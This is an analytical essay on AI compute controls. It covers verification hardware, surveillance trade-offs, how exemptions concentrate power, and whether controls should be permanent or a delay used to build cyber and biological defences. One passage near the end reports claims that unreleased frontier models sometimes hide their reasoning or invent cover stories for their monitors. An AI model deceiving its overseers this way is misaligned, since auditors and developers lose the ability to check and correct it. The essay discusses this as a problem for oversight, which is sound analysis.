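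Such a proof can't enforce a compute threshold, because it doesn't show how much compute the developer used. It could help enforce a limit on what models can do, but a developer might train a model to do badly on the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls preventing this a very difficult open problem.

One proposal is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors on many chips could combine their records to certify that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without disclosing the exact number. They could also block forbidden jobs. This would be the most complete solution for a compute threshold, but it is still far from ready. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues expected that the physical security and the software could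 take several years to develop. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the idea as plausible but without a working prototype. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter estimate for one version, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

Monitoring a data center's cables may be easier than monitoring its chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It would send inspectors hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal it. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to rerun the corresponding work in a secure facility. With 3,200 checks, inspectors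 would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. The device is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Inspectors would never see customers' messages directly, but the operator would have to store everything customers sent and received for as long as the agreement required. Although the system is designed to keep a company's secrets from a rival government, it would create a large new archive of private conversations.

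All these methods need the operator's cooperation or physical access to the hardware, so they cover only chips that the regime already knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computers from their work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even after manufacturers start building guarantees into new chips, older ones would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. An operator that can prove it ran one job honestly still cannot prove that it has no second cluster elsewhere. A supermarket that inspectors flag for its electricity use has no AI chips to which these methods could apply, so its owner can only let someone in to look.

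Petrie and colleagues accept that some people will always have chips outside the system. They expect intelligence agencies, with help from AI, to find anyone who stockpiles unprotected chips or gaming cards. Privacy-preserving verification would therefore protect the privacy of companies that register their hardware, and everyone else would still be subject to ordinary surveillance. As dangerous models need less hardware, inspectors would have to rely more on that surveillance.

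### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If a dangerous capability could run on ordinary personal computers, a government determined to prevent every misuse would have to watch nearly everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility for technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines, for example, a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery.

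According to the hypothesis, at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few want to cause destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

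Bostrom argues that general protection against such technologies would take much stronger policing and global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings, and "freedom officers" review anything suspicious. The base-rate problem would be severe because the system would watch billions of people to find very few culprits.

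*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum post about a draft, describes the panopticon as an extreme hypothetical and predicts that people will mistake it for a recommendation. Bostrom concludes only that the argument gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving toward a point where mass destruction is easy, and he warns against relying too much on governance. His doubt about the trend is less convincing for AI capabilities already known to be dangerous, because there is good evidence that these get cheaper. But cheap access to a model may not make mass destruction easy. Someone who wanted to release a pathogen, for example, would also need materials and a laboratory, and officials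 can control some of those without monitoring everyone's computer.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since even one person in a hundred million would mean about 80 people worldwide. The objection is stronger against the panopticon, because the fewer such people there are, the more of the surveillance falls on people who would never do any harm.

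The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. If governments could halt dangerous AI development while it still took a large data center, they would have to watch far fewer people than if they waited until a gaming card was enough. That is a privacy argument for acting early, although the halt would last only if governments also monitored researchers.

### Whether the guardrails survive

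Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails to keep compute controls well short of mass surveillance:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI.
- Use privacy-preserving methods wherever controls could expose sensitive information.
- Restrict computing in advance only to prevent harms, such as catastrophes, that nobody could make up for afterward.
- Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
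- Limit by law what regulators may demand, with protections such as judicial review, public reports and internal watchdogs.

The exemption for small-scale computing does the most to protect ordinary people. It was easy to justify when Sastry and colleagues proposed it in 2024. They estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments could therefore control these chips and leave almost every other computer alone.

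Controls cannot keep the exemption if they must contain a capability even after it can run on a gaming card. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous AI computing may become harder to separate from consumer computing, and that governments may then have to rely more on other tools. They would keep the exemption and accept that people will gain some risky capabilities on computers outside the controls. Ansari cites a warning from Puri that thresholds low enough to block attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

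Privacy-preserving methods would still protect registered owners at any threshold. Limiting controls to catastrophic harms would protect people less, because that principle would justify controls on laptops if a laptop could cause such a harm. Annual reviews could release outdated chips from control, but a government trying to contain a fixed capability would mostly use the reviews to lower the threshold.

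Judicial review might protect people for longer, since a court can refuse a search warrant however low the threshold is. In the base-rate example, a flagged site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding anything, so a judge who required evidence against the particular owner would probably refuse. To search all 10,000 sites, the government would need much better evidence or a law that let it search without evidence.

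## How tighter controls concentrate power

The officials who run a compute regime gain power over everyone they monitor. Most proposed regimes also give power to the governments and companies that are still allowed to build AI forbidden to everyone else. The three pillars, for example, would keep dangerous models from terrorists but leave the leading companies free to train stronger ones. If the regime holds everyone else to a fixed level of capability, the exempt organizations' advantage grows every year.

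### How an exemption widens the gap

Suppose an exempt laboratory can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while the law limits every other developer to 10²⁴. They all use the same methods, and for simplicity, the laboratory's budget and chip prices stay constant.

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, a run of C operations after t years achieves as much as C × aᵗ operations would today. That product is the run's effective compute. To hold other developers at today's level, regulators have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ / aᵗ, which keeps their effective compute at 10²⁴. The laboratory has no limit, so it gets the full benefit of better methods (the performance effect). Its advantage is:

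(10²⁶ × aᵗ) / 10²⁴ = 100 × aᵗ

The table shows the laboratory's advantage in effective compute if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

| Rule | Today | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others may use 10²⁴ operations, and the limit never changes | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| The limit on others falls as methods improve | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
| The same falling limit applies to the laboratory | None | None | None |

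With threefold growth and a falling limit, the laboratory's lead would be 2,700-fold after three years. Under an unchanging limit, the other developers also benefit from better methods, so the lead stays the same. It grows only when regulators tighten the limit to contain a fixed capability.

In the model by Pilz and colleagues, smaller developers eventually reach any capability the largest investor has reached. A regime with an exemption stops them from catching up but lets the investor keep advancing. The effect on AI capabilities would be smaller than these ratios suggest, because performance rises much more slowly than compute and sometimes stops rising.

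If the laboratory kept its new methods secret, regulators could lower the limit more slowly, because outsiders' training would gain efficiency more slowly. But the gap would still grow, since the laboratory would improve while the outsiders did not.

A halt that applies to everyone avoids this problem. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the leading American and Chinese companies would face the same limit as everyone else. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the researcher Michael Nielsen counts pausing or stopping AI development among the strategies that spread power instead of concentrating it. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.)

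Even a halt could leave some inequality. Whoever trained the strongest model before the halt might keep using it. A government could also secretly exempt its own laboratory, and its advantage would grow the longer others complied and made no progress.

### Among companies

Leading AI companies already have more capable models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some see a solution in keeping the most capable AI inside the companies and offering outsiders products for business, science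 and mathematics.

The unreleased models have already given insiders an advantage in research. Using one that mathematicians elsewhere did not have, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Limits on computing power could prolong the existing gap between a company with an unreleased model and its competitors. At present, the company can expect competitors to match its model, and open-weight models have trailed the best public ones by only a few months. If the law held those competitors at a fixed level, the company could keep its advantage for as long as the law lasted. It would also have a reason to lobby for strict limits on everyone else, and regulators might depend on its experts to decide where to set those limits.

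The companies say they may choose to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed starting to train one recent model to improve security. Delaying training narrows the gap between a company and outsiders, but delaying release widens it if the company keeps using the model itself.

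Nielsen suggests that people deciding how to work on AI safety ask whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds governance and defenses elsewhere in society. The same question is useful for judging regulations. Even with the same compute threshold, a rule that exempts the leading companies from limits on their competitors would make those companies more powerful, while one that funds a public inspectorate with its own experts would build governance outside them.

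### Within a state

Governments would probably want to supervise exempt companies closely, or take them over. This could shift power from companies to the state, and within the state to whoever controls the AI.

Seizing power illegally normally takes the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. They warned about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models. Limits on computing power that include an exemption give whoever is exempt that exclusive access by law.

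Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, so the argument rests on what future AI might do. The United States gives some reason for hope. Nielsen points out that it has never had a military coup, despite the enormous power of its Defense Department, and suggests studying why. If one reason is that an unlawful order has to pass through many people who could refuse it, replacing them with AI would remove some of that protection.

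Presidents and ministers could also gain power without a coup. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government's response to technology "extraordinary": it acts before any harm has occurred, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They think nonproliferation appeals to governments partly because the executive can do much of it alone, whereas protecting society from attacks takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

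American policy in 2026 supports that concern. The Commerce Department's export control on two Anthropic models took both offline for nearly three weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about official control over AI companies, citing the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Broader controls on compute would add a register of chips, records of what data centers run and, in some proposals, the means to switch off chips remotely. An executive branch that controlled all of these could use them against political opponents as well as people training forbidden models.

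Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that surveillance has helped control fires, disease and nuclear material, but that it also gives the people who watch power over the people they watch. A system that relies on the watchers being trustworthy therefore has a single point of failure.

### Between states

Chip controls already treat countries unequally. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, an American company in Malaysia can get advanced chips without the license that a Malaysian company needs. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with equal training limits, but it would at first give only the United States and China a veto.

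A permanent regime could go much further. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the American and Chinese governments will nationalize the first laboratories to build superintelligence. The governments might then take over the AI supply chain and stop anyone from building an unauthorized system. The essayist accepts that this would subject the rest of humanity to their whims.

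The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a formal exemption. It recognizes five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India refused to join, arguing that the treaty discriminated against states without them.

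Exempting some states from AI controls would create more inequality than the nuclear exemption does. A state with a few dozen old warheads can still deter a state with thousands of new ones, so further nuclear development brings a limited advantage. But exempt states could use better AI to improve their weapons, industry and science every year. The other states would then have a growing reason to leave the regime or build AI secretly.

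### Whether new powers keep growing

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government trying to keep advanced AI from being misused will need ever more power. It would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. To do that, it would have to require licenses for new models and control what researchers may publish. Later technologies would raise the same fears, so the government's power over what people may build, publish and study would gradually and permanently expand.

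The argument combines an observation about costs with several predictions about politics.

| Step | Kind of claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability takes less compute every year | Observation | Strongly, although the rate is uncertain |
| Continuing to contain it means controlling smaller facilities | Logic, if the first step continues | It follows unless the capability has a high natural minimum |
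| The government will keep trying to contain it | Prediction | Weakly, since governments have often given up |
| New capabilities will justify new powers | Prediction | It depends on how much they favor attackers |
| The powers will be permanent | Prediction | The historical record is mixed |

The second step is the strongest part of the argument, but it applies only if a government insists on containing the capability. A government can also stop trying to contain it, as the United States repeatedly did with computers. The United States also eventually gave up most of its controls on encryption, even after opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

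Kapoor and Narayanan themselves give an example of a government accepting less power than it first sought. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. They also give a counterexample, in which terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance.

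AI controls may be harder to remove than encryption controls, partly because ending them could help attackers. AI companies exempt from the controls would also profit from the limits on their competitors, whereas companies that wanted to sell encryption campaigned against the limits on it. Chipmakers would still have a reason to oppose AI controls, because restricting who can buy chips reduces their sales.

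Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop, and expect the demands to keep growing if they can't. Some supporters can name a limit. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers, and Toner's limited measures don't involve searching homes for GPUs. Stating a limit answers the charge that these supporters want unlimited power, but a government might well abandon that limit after a major attack.

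### The case for accepting a monopoly

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that concentrated power is the lesser danger. It assumes that superintelligence will make it cheap to design weapons that have no adequate defense. It argues that mutual deterrence can restrain a few states with such weapons but breaks down as the number of owners grows, because eventually one owner will be irrational or careless. It concludes that an authority strong enough to stop everyone else must hold the technology first.

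The essayist thinks that even in the worst case, most people might live well under such a monopoly. If AI made goods and labor extremely cheap, a few rulers with a slight preference for helping others could support everyone at little cost to themselves. Less generous rulers couldn't easily stop them, because the generous ones would also have devastating weapons. The essayist compares this with North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter the much stronger United States.

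A commenter replies that rulers also enjoy dominating people, often more than they enjoy helping them. North Korea's weapons protect its government from outsiders, but its citizens have no similar protection from that government. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political power when firearms made them dangerous to the powerful, and would lose it if only large states had weapons that mattered. The commenter therefore thinks wide access to cheap offensive weapons is good.

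The commenter is right that material comfort doesn't protect anyone from a ruler who can take it away, but the commenter's conclusion about weapons is much less convincing. An engineered virus would kill ordinary people more easily than rulers with bunkers and private doctors, so threatening to release one is a poor way to defend democracy. People have also held governments to account through elections, courts, strikes and officials' refusal to obey. The essayist's case therefore depends on whether these checks could restrain a monopoly on the strongest AI.

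### Safeguards that might restrain it

In discussion with readers, the same essayist proposes making the state harder to overthrow, as is done with the control of nuclear weapons, instead of dividing superintelligence among rivals. Military conspirators could in theory hold the country hostage with these weapons, but the chain of command is so wide and complex that too many people would have to take part.

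Controls on nuclear weapons protect against misuse by subordinates better than misuse by the person at the top. The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, and the checks further down mainly ensure that the order is genuine. Nuclear weapons are also of little use for governing a country day to day, whereas officials could routinely use AI to investigate, persuade and administer.

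Stricter limits make it harder to share control among many people because decisions have to be made faster. On the earlier assumptions, a data center with 100,000 H100s could reach a limit of 10²³ operations in about 17 minutes. A large committee could not meet in time to stop the run, so the power to switch off chips would pass to a few officials or to software. The regime could let a few people stop a run but require many to approve training or using the strongest models. Even then, those few could abuse their power by shutting down an opponent's computers.

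International control would divide authority among governments that distrust each other. Engineers could design chips to start a large job only after each of several governments had approved it with a cryptographic signature. No government could then secretly run its own large jobs on those chips, but each could block the others' projects, including harmless or defensive ones. A larger group of governments would represent more of the world but find it harder to agree on each new limit. If only two governments held the signing keys, they could cooperate to deny approval to everyone else.

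Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, suit a temporary delay much better than permanent controls. Suppose lawmakers pass a five-year control on a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train. If the computing power needed falls tenfold each year, a single H100-equivalent will be enough by the time the law expires, so the argument for renewing the law will be stronger than the original argument for passing it.

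Past sunset clauses have had mixed results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It let the other two lapse in 2020. A better design might put the expiry date on the exemption. If lawmakers didn't renew it, the exempt laboratories would have to obey the same limits as everyone else.

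Shared access would let people benefit from AI they aren't allowed to build. The LessWrong essayist imagines a superhuman medical researcher that anyone can use to develop drugs but that can't help with biological weapons. This could spread much of the wealth, but the provider would still decide who could use the system and for what. The essayist expects restrictions on some uses in robotics, AI research, biology, engineering and materials science. As the list of dangerous uses grew, the shared version would fall further behind the monopoly's own.

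Independent audits of the exempt laboratories have an important advantage over the rest of the regime, because auditors have the same few places to examine even as a falling threshold gives inspectors more places to search for forbidden training. Auditors could check who uses the strongest models, what instructions those models follow, and whether anyone has given them hidden loyalties.

Auditing each laboratory would become harder, though. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Auditors may need equally capable AI to detect this, and because the regime would forbid them to build it, they would have to borrow it from the laboratory they were auditing. Nielsen notes that outside testers of closed models already have limited access and want to stay on good terms with the developer. A law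 could give auditors full access, public funding and the right to report to the legislature and courts, but they would still need a way to confirm that the laboratory had shown them every model it was using.

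## Permanent control or a delay used to build defences

How much a regime erodes privacy and concentrates power depends largely on how long it has to last. A government that wants to keep a capability from everyone else forever must keep lowering the threshold and searching smaller sites. If it only wants time to prepare, it can stop once hospitals, utilities and public health agencies can cope with the capability. Supporters of permanent control doubt that these institutions will ever be able to cope with every capability.

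### The case for permanent control

The argument starts from capabilities that are offense-dominant, meaning that they help attackers more than defenders even when the defenders have better tools. A defender has to protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one. For example, someone who releases an engineered virus can choose the time and place. Defenders then have to notice the outbreak, develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. AI could speed up much of this work, but the attacker would still have a head start.

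Withholding chips and methods only delays other countries, so supporters of permanent control conclude that somebody must act against countries that refuse to cooperate. One supporter says on the forum LessWrong that nuclear nonproliferation works only because its members are willing and able to bomb the enrichment plants of states that break the rules.

This exaggerates the role of force. Most states without nuclear weapons never needed such a threat to keep them from building any, and force has not always been an option. Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but nobody attacked North Korea before it tested its first bomb in 2006. Force would be even less useful against AI once training no longer needed a large data center, because a server rack is much harder to find.

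The same writer thinks the United States and China could act together against unauthorized superintelligence, because neither wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction and both would keep their lead over other countries. The writer points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit nuclear and biological weapons, although they were further apart ideologically and economically than the United States and China are now. American officials also kept working secretly with Chinese leaders after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. The writer is least sure whether officials would understand the danger in time.

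The history of biological weapons is less encouraging. The Soviet Union helped create the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Its scientists could work in laboratories that looked like ordinary medical or agricultural ones. A small AI facility would be easy to disguise in the same way, so each government would have reason to suspect the other of cheating.

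### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed part of this aim. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

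*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) advises both governments to keep the talks modest. It recommends exchanging technical practices on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, without anything resembling an arms control treaty. It would also leave out export controls and policy on open-weight models. That may be good advice for getting talks started, but a coalition that controlled the world's AI chips would have to settle those questions.

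The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

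Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. The dispute over American chip controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

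None of these announcements limits training, requires chips to be counted or commits either government to act against a third country. They could still be a first step. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of 100,000 in five years.

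### The odds of lasting 50 years

A permanent regime would also have to survive changes of leader, trade disputes and wars. Suppose that it has the same chance, p, of failing in every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance that it lasts n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the regime has a 2 percent risk of failing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is about 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). If the yearly risk is 1 percent, that chance is about 61 percent. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.2 percent.

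Nuclear non-proliferation gives a rough comparison for these risks, which nobody can measure for a regime that doesn't exist. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa built several before dismantling them. That is four failures in 56 years, or about 7 percent a year. Most people consider the treaty a success because each new nuclear state gained only its own weapons. But if one failure let somebody publish a dangerous AI model, everyone could have it. An AI regime with a 7 percent yearly risk of such a failure would have about a 3 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

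The yearly risk would rise as the threshold falls. Each time the government lowers it, more people own enough hardware to break the rules, and inspectors are less likely to find any one of them. The parties also have to agree on each new limit, so every revision gives them a chance to leave. The controls become more intrusive too, which gives voters and companies more reason to oppose them. The risk might level off if the capability needs a large minimum amount of compute.

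Even a slow rise makes a big difference over several decades. In the last row of the table, the risk starts at 1 percent and grows by a twentieth each year, so it doubles about every 14 years.

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 2 percent | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 1 percent at first, growing by a twentieth each year | 88% | 62% | 12% |

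The risk in the last row reaches 11 percent by the fiftieth year. This is a mild assumption, because the facility needed for training could shrink tenfold in a single year.

Short controls are much more likely to last their full term. A three-year control has a 94 percent chance of doing so if the yearly risk of failure is 2 percent, and an 86 percent chance if it is 5 percent. This doesn't show that a delay is enough, because the capability will still spread after the three years.

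### The case for delay

Toner wants governments to use the time before a capability spreads to make it less dangerous. Her adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it. It ends when models with that capability become widely available.

Limited controls can allow more time to build defences by slowing the spread of a dangerous capability, and better forecasts can let that work start earlier. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, in which people attempt steps toward making a biological weapon with and without a model's help. If a trial shows that a model is close to being useful, officials have a reason to start preparing.

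Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a framework for deciding what to prepare. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who has them from adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread. Adaptation can happen at three points, which they illustrate with terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid:

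- Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. For example, governments can cooperate to track and prosecute the attackers.
- Defense makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. The grid's operator can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software.
- Remedy limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the grid.

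Remedies help even if nobody foresaw the attack. A hospital's backup generator, for example, keeps the lights on whether the grid failed because of an AI model, a human hacker or a storm.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They acknowledge that societies are often slow to adapt. People took decades to act against smoking after scientists understood its effects. Agencies may lack money or skilled staff, the public may not understand the danger, and countries may fail to coordinate.

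In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also favor resilience. They point out that governments didn't restrict access to computers when internet worms began causing billions of dollars of damage. Companies instead improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Many separate defenses have to fail before an attack does its full damage, whereas a control on AI models can fail all at once.

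But the many separate defenses need many people to act, including the staff of thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is partly why the US government has done so little.

Delay is therefore enough only if the defenses are ready before the capability spreads. Let B be the length of the buffer, S the time before anyone starts preparing, and D the time it takes to build adequate defenses. The condition is:

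S + D ≤ B

If officials could foresee a capability a year before the first model had it, and outsiders took six months to copy that model, B would be 18 months. That would be enough time to build defenses that took a year, if work began within six months of the forecast, but not defenses that took two years. "Adequate" also needs a definition. Banks and shops tolerate some fraud, but a single failure of a pandemic defense could lead to millions of deaths.

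### Testing the condition against cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

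OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did as well, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run.

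| Result reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Some real targets still seem to be beyond these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware,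 in which that model completed 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the top category, "Elite."

Defenders had only about four months between the first success in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August, or somewhat longer if careful observers expected the capability before April.

Organizations can fix many known flaws in that time, but rarely all of them. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the serious flaws that the US government had listed because attackers were already using them. About 8 percent were still open after a year. If a company had ten such flaws, each with an independent 8 percent chance of remaining open, the chance that at least one would remain open is 57 percent (1 − 0.92¹⁰). In practice, open flaws probably cluster in badly run networks, so those networks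 are less safe than this estimate suggests and the others are safer.

Organizations that are slowest to install fixes can suffer badly. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had been using in its own operations. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted hospitals across Britain. In June, Russian military hackers used it, along with other methods, in the NotPetya attack, which caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Many of the victims could have installed the fix but had not.

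AI can now speed up attackers' work, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. It can also help programmers write fixes faster, but somebody still has to install them. A hospital or power plant may have to test each update on specialized equipment and wait until that equipment can be safely shut down.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic because defenders have coped with a similar change before. For years, anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because a company can test its own code and systems more thoroughly than an outsider can. This precedent is encouraging for finding flaws, but it is less relevant to the models in the institute's tests, which also worked out how to use the flaws and carried out the rest of the attack without help.

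In April, the AI Security Institute recommended basic precautions such as regular updates and strict control over who can use which systems. These precautions are still worthwhile, but the December results suggest that even a well-configured network needs people or software watching for intruders. The institute has not shown how well the newest models do against an active security team. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

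Buffers for different capabilities also overlap, so defenders who spent the summer preparing for models like Mythos Preview may have to start again for models like GPT-6.2 Astra. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Large organizations commonly take a year to overhaul their security, and at that rate the tasks would become nearly six times as long in that time.

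Large software companies therefore probably meet the condition for delay, because they can use the best models early and send updates to their customers automatically. Many hospitals, utilities and local governments probably don't meet it, and a few more months of secrecy wouldn't change that unless somebody used the time to pay for the work.

### Testing the condition against engineered viruses

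Biological attacks need materials and practical skill as well as information. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily trying to produce anthrax but grew a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. An AI model could correct a mistake like that. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society can still make the later steps of an attack harder, for example by tracking dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

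Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Governments have had more than a year and a half since then to prepare, but their record on DNA screening shows they can waste such time.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024, the Biden administration issued screening rules that covered only purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The technology for basic screening already existed, so most of the delay was in S, the time before anyone acts, rather than D.

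DNA screening has an important advantage over compute controls, because its rules don't have to tighten every time AI becomes more efficient. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model, but the length of a virus's genome stays the same. The rules do have to keep up with DNA synthesis, which is also getting cheaper. Laboratories can now make their own DNA with small machines, so screening has to cover those machines as well as the companies that take orders. AI tools can also redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software doesn't recognise them, and the software then has to be updated.

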